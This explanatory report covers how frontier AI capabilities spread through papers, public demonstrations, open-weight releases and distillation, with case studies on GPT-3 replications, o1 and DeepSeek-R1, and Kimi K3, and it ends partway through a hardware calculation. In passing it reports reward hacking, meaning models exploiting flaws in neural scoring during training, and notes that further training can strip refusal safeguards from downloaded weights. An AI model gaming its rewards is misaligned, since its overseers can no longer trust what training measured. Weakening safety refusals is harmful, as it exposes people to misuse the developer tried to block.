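# How frontier AI capabilities spread through publication, open release and imitation

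## What spreads between AI developers, and by which routes

In AI development, diffusion is the spread of models, code, data and methods from one developer to others. A handful of companies build the frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Other companies, universities and governments often reach a similar level some months later. The first developer to reach a capability is the leader, and one that reaches it later is a follower. Followers rarely start from nothing. They read the leader's papers, learn from public products what is possible, download models others have released, or train on a stronger model's answers. Writers who see a danger in this tend to call it proliferation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for regulating the most capable models, uses that term and warns that many more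 people could misuse a frontier model than could build one, because it costs a great deal to create and far less to use.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start at arbitrary values, and training sets them. They are then stored in an ordinary file. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, presents six models, the largest of which has about 379 billion weights that take up 758 gigabytes. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model and alter it by training it further.

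Most of a model's training happens in pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers gives the model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens.

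Developers measure the effort as training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each weight in use. By that rule, pretraining the K2 Team's largest model, which uses about 23.6 billion of its weights for any one token, took roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

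After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a human rater or an automatic checker scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its largest model, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights into one model, looked for remaining gaps and closed some with a final round of supervised fine-tuning. These steps took 13.3 days of running time.

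Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. These traces are especially useful to imitators, who can train on worked solutions as well as results.

Besides data and chips, AI developers need algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of methods that yield more capability from the same computing power or data. For instance, one of the K2 Team's smaller models nearly matches a conventional model trained on the same data while using one-seventh as many weights for each token. Finding such a design takes experiments, but developers who read the published result can skip most of them.

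### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Developers differ in how much of all this they release, and with a closed model they release none of it. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and outsiders use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system in which text goes in, a hidden procedure runs, and text comes out. Users cannot tell whether the procedure involves several models and filters. Claude and GPT are closed models. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, but they still keep the weights and can monitor what customers do, change the model or cut off access.

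An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. For research purposes, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the network's design, and enough code to run the model on any input and read off the probabilities it assigns. DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are well-known Chinese open-weight models, but their terms of use vary. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) contrasted DeepSeek's permissive licence, which allows users to modify and resell the model, with custom licences such as the one for Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once they pass a threshold of $20 million.

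People often loosely call such models "open source", although most come without the training code or data. A fully open model includes both. For its six models, the K2 Team released the final weights, 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs, and 17 code repositories.

Developers and critics disagree about what counts as fully open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024 that requires the code, the weights, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy object that an equivalent dataset is not the original one (*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, 2026). *OPEN-1B* (2026) adds that ordinary training is not deterministic,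 so even a developer who follows a complete recipe cannot reproduce the run exactly. These points matter a good deal to scientists who want to check a result, but less to a follower, who only needs a model of equal ability.

### Four routes

The opening paragraph paraphrases a definition of diffusion by Ben Cottier, who studied how models resembling OpenAI's GPT-3 spread between 2020 and 2022. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he uses the word "artifacts" for everything that can spread in this way, from datasets and code to algorithmic insights and finished models. A follower does not have to obtain the same artifact, because a model that does roughly the same job also counts. Economists and journalists also use the word for the public's adoption of AI, which is a separate matter, since a country can have millions of chatbot users even if none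 of its companies can train a chatbot.

Artifacts and the knowledge behind them travel by different routes, and each route leaves the follower with different work to do.

| Route | What it transfers | What the follower must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and technical reports | Algorithmic insights, design choices and training settings, sometimes with code | Data, training compute, and engineers who can make the method work |
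| Public demonstrations | Knowledge that a result is achievable and worth paying for | The method, and everything needed to carry it out |
| Released weights | A finished model to run, study and alter | Computers to run it on; for a new model, data, training compute and methods as well |
| Distillation | Part of a stronger model's behaviour, by way of its answers | Access to the stronger model, questions to put to it, a model to train, and compute for the training |

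The demonstration is the least tangible of these, since no file or formula changes hands, but it influences decisions. A company considering a very expensive training run learns a great deal from seeing a rival's run succeed. Cottier judged that before GPT-3, Google's AI labs had lacked this kind of knowledge more than they lacked chips or engineers.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so the method also works on closed models. Distillation can help developers behind the frontier narrow the gap, but the *International AI Safety Report* points out that it cannot advance the frontier by itself because it requires an existing teacher.

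Developers mix these routes. In March 2023, Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA, a model whose weights Meta had made available to researchers, on sample answers from an OpenAI model. The work cost less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues listed the result, Alpaca, as an example of proliferation, but added that later research suggested the method fell short of the larger model's capabilities. Developers can also copy a released model's design without using its weights. The K2 Team trained its models from scratch but gave three of them the same depth, width and attention layout as Alibaba's Qwen3 models of similar size.

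Stolen weights and staff who change employers carry capabilities between developers as well, but both lie outside the scope of this account.

Capabilities take time to spread by any route. The capability lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. Measuring this lag requires a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. The ECI gives each model a single score, estimated from results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. On that scale, the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025. People who have to prepare for dangerous uses of AI care about a slightly different interval, the adaptation buffer, which runs from a capability's first appearance at the frontier until it is widely available. Developers sometimes try to lengthen this buffer through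 staged release, in which they give access in steps, starting with a few users or a smaller version of the model.

### Using a capability and producing one

Saying that a firm or country "has" a frontier capability can mean that people there can use it, or that they can produce it and the next one when the frontier moves. People often confuse the two, especially when discussing open-weight models, because downloading a model can look like catching up.

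In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). The company reported that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but outperformed the other models in its tests. Moonshot then published the weights, a technical report and parts of the software it uses to train and run models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

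A university that downloads K3 has the model's full capabilities, in the sense that it can run the model on machines it controls, keep its data private, inspect the network and fine-tune it for its own purposes. Moonshot AI cannot turn the model off. Running K3 is not cheap, because Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more linked AI chips, but that is a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run requires.

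If the university wants to make K3 itself, or a better successor, the weights will tell it very little about how the model was trained. Moonshot described how it collected its training data but did not release the data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. The company credits changes to the network's design, together with "refined training and data recipes", with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. The university can learn the design from the release, but its knowledge of the recipes is limited to what Moonshot chose to write down. Other open-weight releases generally leave similar gaps. *Puro-2B* (2026) lists the exact training text, the order in which the model saw it and the complete state of the training run among the things that stay private, and concludes that an independent group cannot reconstruct the run. A fully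 open release like the K2 Team's would supply most of the missing information, but the university would still need chips for pretraining and people who know what to do when a run of that size goes wrong.

Far more organisations can usually use a given model than could have made it. In 2022, Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the means to run a GPT-3-like model on their own setup. At the time, only well-funded companies and their partners were publicly known to have trained one.

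Being able to use a model also makes it easier to produce new ones, however. Someone who holds a model's weights can train it further without repeating the pretraining, or use it to train another model. A capable model can also do some of a developer's work. Moonshot AI reports that late in K3's development an early version of the model handled most of the team's kernel optimisation, the tuning of the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anyone who downloads K3 can use it for the same work. As models get better at AI research, access to one gives a follower more help in producing the next, though the follower still needs data and training compute.

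People disagree about whether anyone should try to slow this spread. Open release lets researchers, small firms and poorer countries build on models they could not afford to train. Lambert notes that some of its supporters also distrust any arrangement that leaves powerful AI in the hands of a few. But nobody can recall weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards, so much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible.

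## Learning methods from papers and public demonstrations

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The paper described the model's design, its size and the mix of text in its training data. OpenAI did not release the weights, so outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an API. Companies that wanted a similar model of their own had to build one, using the paper as a guide. Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities cover attempts to do so up to late 2022.

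### GPT-3 and its followers

Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its weights for every token and took at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Seven of the nine met that definition. The other two, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly weaker, but he found them interesting for other reasons. Most of his figures on cost and staffing are estimates.

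DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, with 280 billion weights, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish a paper on it for another year. A deliberate copy of GPT-3 took much longer. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same design as the original, was trained from random weights and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. The first to qualify was OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 by his count. It barely met the standard, scoring about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, so by a stricter standard replication took longer than 23 months.

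| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (90% interval: $5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's. Much of the saving came from newer chips, since the Nvidia A100s Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used. Meta's engineers could also draw on methods and software that others had published in the meantime.

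Cottier judged that the GPT-3 paper left no major algorithmic puzzles for groups trying to replicate the model, and collecting the raw training text would have cost only about $660,000. The main obstacle was paying for computing power, followed by finding people who knew how to train very large networks. Money and expertise could partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million for computing, because that budget left almost no room for mistakes. A group with about $10 million could afford failed runs and would need only about four people with two years of relevant full-time experience between them.

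EleutherAI, an independent research collective, made the only other explicit attempt to copy GPT-3 that Cottier knew of. The cloud company CoreWeave gave it free computing power, but not enough to match GPT-3. EleutherAI's best model used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and performed significantly worse.

Most developers who followed GPT-3 changed something instead of trying to copy it. Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models that came before OPT-175B, some of them outside his case studies, and all nine had deliberate changes. Gopher and Google's PaLM were larger than GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo used a different tokenizer with a bigger vocabulary, and DeepMind's Chinchilla made better use of a given amount of training compute. Cottier calls this incremental research, and developers had clear incentives to do it. A company that could afford to copy GPT-3 could spend a similar amount on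 a model that beat it or worked better in Chinese, and researchers find it easier to publish something new.

None of the nine developers made their weights widely available, however, so researchers who wanted to inspect or modify a model of this kind still had none to use. Meta met some of this demand by letting researchers apply for the weights of OPT-175B. From then on, far more people had obtained a GPT-3-like model by downloading one than by building one.

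### What OpenAI revealed about o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), contained test scores, sample traces and a short description of the approach, but did not explain the training in enough detail for another developer to follow.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. With 64 attempts at each problem and a majority vote, o1 reached 83%. OpenAI credited a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught the model to reason productively. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily as the company used more computing power, in one case for reinforcement learning and in the other to let the model think longer about each question. Rivals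 could infer that both uses of computing power improved performance.

OpenAI did not disclose what the model was rewarded for, which problems it practised on, or whether a separate program searched through possible solutions. It also hid the raw traces from users and showed them only a summary. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation. Three of the model's developers gave a talk that October, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which has the same title as the announcement. They described the training in general terms, saying it taught the model to split problems into steps and correct its errors.

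Outsiders also had older clues that OpenAI was working on reasoning. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, mentions OpenAI's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown and a paper on process rewards, which score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. The process-rewards paper also suggested a method.

A team based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University dates its attempt to replicate o1 from the day the model came out. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li et al., 2024) covers the team's first month. The team began with eight sample traces that OpenAI had published. The traces were longer for harder problems, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked the places where the model reconsidered. The team guessed that o1 had learned from whole explorations, including wrong turns, whereas most training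 data contains only tidy solutions.

To produce such explorations, Qin and colleagues tried searching a tree of possible reasoning steps, using a process reward model to flag the bad ones. They also let a model choose when to continue, reflect or backtrack, set two models to debate each other, and considered having people write down everything they thought while solving a problem. A small mathematics model scored about 8 percentage points higher when fine-tuned on 327 explorations than when fine-tuned on conventional solutions. The team called this kind of training the most crucial component of o1 that it had decoded so far, but conceded that it lacked the evidence to check its ideas about how o1 worked. Its second report, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), turned to training on o1's answers.

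That December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, offered a more complete reconstruction. They expected o1's training to include tree search, in which a program generates many partial or complete solutions and keeps the promising ones. They thought simple sampling might be too inefficient because long reasoning traces can go in so many directions. They also emphasised dense rewards, which give feedback throughout a solution, and suggested that developers might have to design behaviour such as reflection and error correction by hand and teach it to the model before reinforcement learning began. They guessed that o1 used a simpler method when answering users, revising its own work within a single long trace.

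These guesses were reasonable because a trace may contain hundreds of steps, and a single mark at the end does not show which step went wrong. They also had a famous precedent in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which reached superhuman strength by combining tree search with learning.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

In January 2025, about four months after the o1 announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 and explained its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* in September and described the method and its settings in detail.

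DeepSeek's main experiment produced a preliminary model, R1-Zero. The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had been pretrained but not post-trained. They gave it questions whose answers a computer could check. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For a programming problem, the computer ran the model's code against tests. The model also earned a reward for placing its reasoning between two markers before the answer, but no part of the reward depended on the quality of that reasoning.

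The learning algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had published in 2024. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the others. The result is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

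| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. A correct answer is reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rare. One correct answer out of sixteen would have an advantage of 3.87, while each of two correct answers out of four would have an advantage of only 1. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Good practice questions are therefore ones the model solves some of the time, and a base model too weak to ever solve them would not improve.

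Two further terms in the algorithm keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much an update can raise the training objective by changing an answer's probability. The other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

An older and widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates how much reward to expect and judges each answer against that estimate. The estimate comes from a second network, usually about as large as the model. This network takes up memory and computing power, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, so a follower has one less large network to run.

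DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 answers per question. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers. Its reasoning grew longer as training went on, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had given it examples of such behaviour during this training. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

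Some of the capability probably came from pretraining, though. DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. DeepSeek acknowledged that its web data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, but said it had not added them on purpose. Critics have accused the company of going further and distilling American models, which would be a different way of acquiring a capability.

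R1-Zero was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a trace. To make a usable product, DeepSeek put the base model through a longer sequence of training:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable reasoning traces.
2. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems. For these, DeepSeek sampled several answers from the model and kept only the correct ones.
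4. A second round of reinforcement learning, which also covered general requests. Here separate neural networks scored the answers for helpfulness and safety.

The extra stages mainly made the model a more useful assistant. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model answers everyday requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. On the AIME, R1 was only slightly ahead, at 79.8%. The two stages of reinforcement learning also used different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, explains that DeepSeek could safely introduce neural scoring networks only once the model's reasoning was solid. Even then, DeepSeek used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because with longer training the model might start to exploit flaws in the scoring, a problem known as reward hacking.

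### The guesses about o1 after R1

R1-Zero did without most of what outsiders had thought a model like o1 would need.

| Guess in late 2024 | DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Tree search to find good solutions during training | Sixteen separate attempts at each question |
| Rewards for individual reasoning steps | A reward for the final answer and its format |
| Lessons in reflection and backtracking before reinforcement learning | None; the behaviour developed during training |
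| Revision within one long trace when answering users | The same |

DeepSeek rejected neural reward models for reasoning tasks, including those that score individual steps, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power. Fine-tuning on a small set of readable reasoning traces hurt performance at first. An intermediate version of R1 trained this way scored only 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero, but the first round of reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%.

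Zeng and colleagues may still have been right about o1, because DeepSeek showed only that a simpler method was enough. They were right that reinforcement learning was central and that a program could check answers in mathematics and code. Qin and colleagues were right that wrong turns and corrections in the traces mattered, but they put a lot of work into creating them, while R1-Zero produced them without being shown any. A follower doesn't have to discover the leader's method, as long as it finds one that works.

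R1's published scores were close to o1's or better. DeepSeek reported 79.8% on the AIME and a rating of 2,029 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, compared with the 74% and 1,673 that OpenAI had announced for o1. Each company ran its own tests. On a set of benchmarks that SemiAnalysis later compiled, R1 was 12.1 points behind o1 on a 100-point scale. Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek closed the remaining gap with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1 appeared. Ege Erdil wrote in a January 2025 analysis, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* index, that R1 rivals o1 at 30 times lower cost.

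Other developers were soon working along the same lines. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (June 2025) cites R1 alongside QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team; DAPO, an open-source system for large-scale reinforcement learning; and Adaptive Group Policy Optimization, which, judging by its name, is a variation on GRPO. Several other projects it cites deal with a side effect of this kind of training, the tendency of reasoning models to write far more than a question requires. Some of these teams may have begun before DeepSeek published, so the list is better evidence of how fast the field grew than of how many developers copied R1.

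### What a demonstration is worth

In both cases, followers learned that the result was possible before they knew any details of the method. A small example shows why this matters to a company deciding what to fund.

Suppose a training project would cost $100 million and bring in $300 million if it succeeded. The managers think there is a 25% chance that the idea can work at all and, if it can, an 80% chance that their engineers can make it work. The project therefore has a 20% chance of success. Its expected revenue is 20% of $300 million, or $60 million, which is less than the cost, so they turn it down.

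Then a rival releases a product that does what the project was meant to do. The managers still know nothing about the method, but their estimate of the chance that one exists rises from 25% to nearly 100%. This raises the project's chance of success to about 80% and its expected revenue to $240 million. Even if coming second halved the revenue, the project would be expected to bring in $120 million and would still be worth funding.

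A demonstration also affects what people do after a failure. Without one, a failed first attempt should lead the managers in the example above to cut their estimate of the chance that the idea works at all from 25% to about 6%, and most would give up. If a rival has already succeeded, they can blame their own approach and try another. In practice, they may still fail, because the rival may have used a method they never think of or had advantages they cannot match.

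Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that sped up developers of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. Google and DeepMind had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind to build larger models.

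It is hard to say how much time this saved. Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 brought forward the work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months. DeepMind seems to have been developing Gopher's predecessors before GPT-3 appeared, and might have reached a similar scale fairly soon anyway.

OpenAI's graphs for o1 showed rivals that the method worked and that accuracy kept rising with more compute, which helped them judge how much compute would be worth using. DeepSeek then showed that a fairly simple method was enough. This may have been just as useful to smaller developers, who could skip more elaborate methods.

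### What papers leave out

Reading a paper is seldom enough to reproduce the result, because successful teams also rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. Guo and colleagues concluded that better reasoning depends mainly on hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power for reinforcement learning. Each of these takes more work than the short list suggests, and the method also requires a strong base model, which the list omits.

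Failed runs are the most obvious omission from papers. Qin and colleagues complained that conventional papers focus on successes and typically do not detail setbacks, so other teams repeat the same mistakes. They therefore published their own failed attempts, and their second report proposed a 100-point checklist for grading how openly o1 replication teams document their work. PanGu-alpha, one of the weaker models in Cottier's study, shows how little outsiders can learn about a disappointing result. Its developers seem to have stopped training too early, but Cottier could not tell whether they had run out of time or money or hit a technical problem they could not fix.

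A developer that imitates a published model has to pay for its own failed attempts. A researcher at an AI safety lab told Cottier that a team needs enough computing power to train a large model several times, because the first try will probably not work. Cottier's cost estimates assume that experiments and failed attempts bring the total to roughly three times the cost of the final run. He based that multiplier on his own intuition and one expert's opinion, which suggests that developers publish little on the subject.

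Preparing training data can take a lot of work even when a paper describes the process well. For R1, DeepSeek collected 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar site. The sites do not publish the tests they use to judge solutions, so DeepSeek had to create its own. It had an earlier model write programs that generate test cases, then discarded any test that correct solutions failed. From the rest, it chose tests that caught mistakes in known incorrect solutions. To make the readable traces for the first stage of R1's training, DeepSeek had people rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, asked a language model to produce more in the same style, and had people check the results. The company released samples of its training data along with the models, but anyone else who wants the rest has to repeat the work.

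Engineering skill is harder still to put into a paper. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google, told Cottier that designing a model is very different from training it across a fleet of machines, and that industry labs have an advantage over universities because they can hire good engineers. Even when a paper gives its settings, it usually leaves out the experience that led to them. Guo and colleagues give the value they used for the clip ratio, which controls how much GRPO's updates can change the model. They warn that a lower value can weaken the model and a higher one can make training unstable. A team with a different model or different data would have to find its own value, and would need people who can recognise the signs of a wrong one.

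Some of this skill spreads through software. An engineer who has worked out how to split a model across thousands of chips can build the solution into a program, and its users then need to understand less of the problem. Cottier found that open-source training tools, datasets, smaller models and published details all helped followers build GPT-3-like models, even though the models themselves stayed closed. He calls this a diffusion cascade. His finding suggests that a developer who wants to keep a capability to itself would have to be careful about releasing these related resources as well as the model.

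### How much of frontier practice is public

By 2026, outsiders could learn a good deal about how followers train their models from fully open releases like the K2 Team's and detailed papers like DeepSeek's on R1. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave no comparable detail. When a leader keeps its methods secret, the best evidence of what others have worked out is often how quickly they match its results.

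Cloutier and colleagues found a recurring pattern in those results across three eras of language models: early scaling from 2022 to 2024, reasoning from 2024 to 2025, and agents since 2025. In each era, one company makes a breakthrough, builds it into a product and pulls ahead. Other developers then identify the important advance, reproduce it and close the gap. In the first era, open-weight models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, the early ChatGPT model that the researchers use as their starting point, until July 2024. In the second, DeepSeek took eight and a half months to match o1. In the third, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The researchers conclude that open-weight models have caught up about twice as fast in each new era.

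The latest era may be the hardest to judge from test scores. The authors argue that Anthropic led because it combined a reliable model with a good harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Competitors can try such a product themselves, but they can match its benchmark scores more easily than they can make something people prefer to use. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the authors' own tests, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work. They chose the tests partly by personal taste, and they note that developers can train models specifically to do well on public benchmarks.

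Cloutier and colleagues believe that no method stays secret forever, but they attribute the shrinking gaps partly to distillation, so their figures do not show how much followers learned from papers and demonstrations alone. The figures also understate a leader's head start, because they count from the day a model is released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, and during that time its rivals had no public demonstration of the model to learn from.

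## Downloading released models

A developer that learns a method from a paper still has to train a model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it as soon as suitable computers are ready. For example, Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, to users on 16 July 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to release the weights by 27 July. On 27 July, the chip maker AMD (2026) published instructions for running them.

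The weights are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, as 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. The release also includes a description of the network's layout, code for running it and a technical report, but not the training data, which open releases normally leave out. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

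### What people do with the weights

The simplest way to use a released model is to run it unchanged on one's own machines, which keeps the data private. Small models also work offline. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo in December, it said customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data.

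Downloaders can adapt a model by fine-tuning it, for example on a law firm's past contracts. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. Downloaders can also use reinforcement learning. Meta supported both methods when it released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights, in October, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). A small company with good practice problems can therefore start from a much stronger model than it could afford to pretrain.

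Some developers want a larger change, such as fluency in a language the model handles poorly, so they resume pretraining on new text. They would usually prefer to start from a base model, the version before post-training, but fewer developers of open models now release one, according to *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

Downloaders can also shrink a model. Developers typically train with 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size but usually makes the model somewhat worse. Moonshot avoided most of this loss of quality in K3 by rounding the weights before each use during training, from supervised fine-tuning onward, so the model learned to work well with the rounded values.

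Other developers can copy the design and train their own weights. The files that Moonshot AI published with an earlier model, Kimi K2, include one called "configuration_deepseek.py", which reflects the DeepSeek design that K2 follows. Outsiders also improve on what they download, and Moonshot can use their work as freely as anyone else. For example, *GC-MoE K3* (2026) starts from the published dimensions of K3's layers and looks for faster ways to run them.

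Companies have built products on other firms' weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Users soon found signs that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor confirmed. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. By that account, downloading the base saved Cursor about a quarter of the compute, along with the work of collecting pretraining data and completing a very large training run successfully.

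### Safeguards, recall and the LLaMA leak

A developer cannot filter requests, suspend accounts or fix mistakes when a copy of its model runs on someone else's machine. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also depends on its weights, so further training can weaken or remove it, sometimes by accident. The developer cannot withdraw access either, because every copy works as well as the original. At least one private user has already put a copy of Moonshot AI's K3 files online. Moonshot could delete its own page and sue people who violate the licence, but people could still run the copies they had saved.

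Developers therefore have to take precautions before release. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it had given the model additional safety training because its weights would be public. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Removing knowledge has the advantage of not relying on the model to refuse.

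Developers have little control over a model's weights once they share them, as Meta found early on. In February 2023 it offered the LLaMA weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not stop them from spreading. Within weeks, hobbyists were running compressed versions on laptops with llama.cpp, a free program written for the purpose. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. People still use llama.cpp, and Meta lists it among the programs that can run Muse Spark Open.

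### What it takes to run Kimi K3

To run at a useful speed, a model normally needs all its weights in the fast memory attached to AI chips. At 4 bits each, K3's weights take up:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

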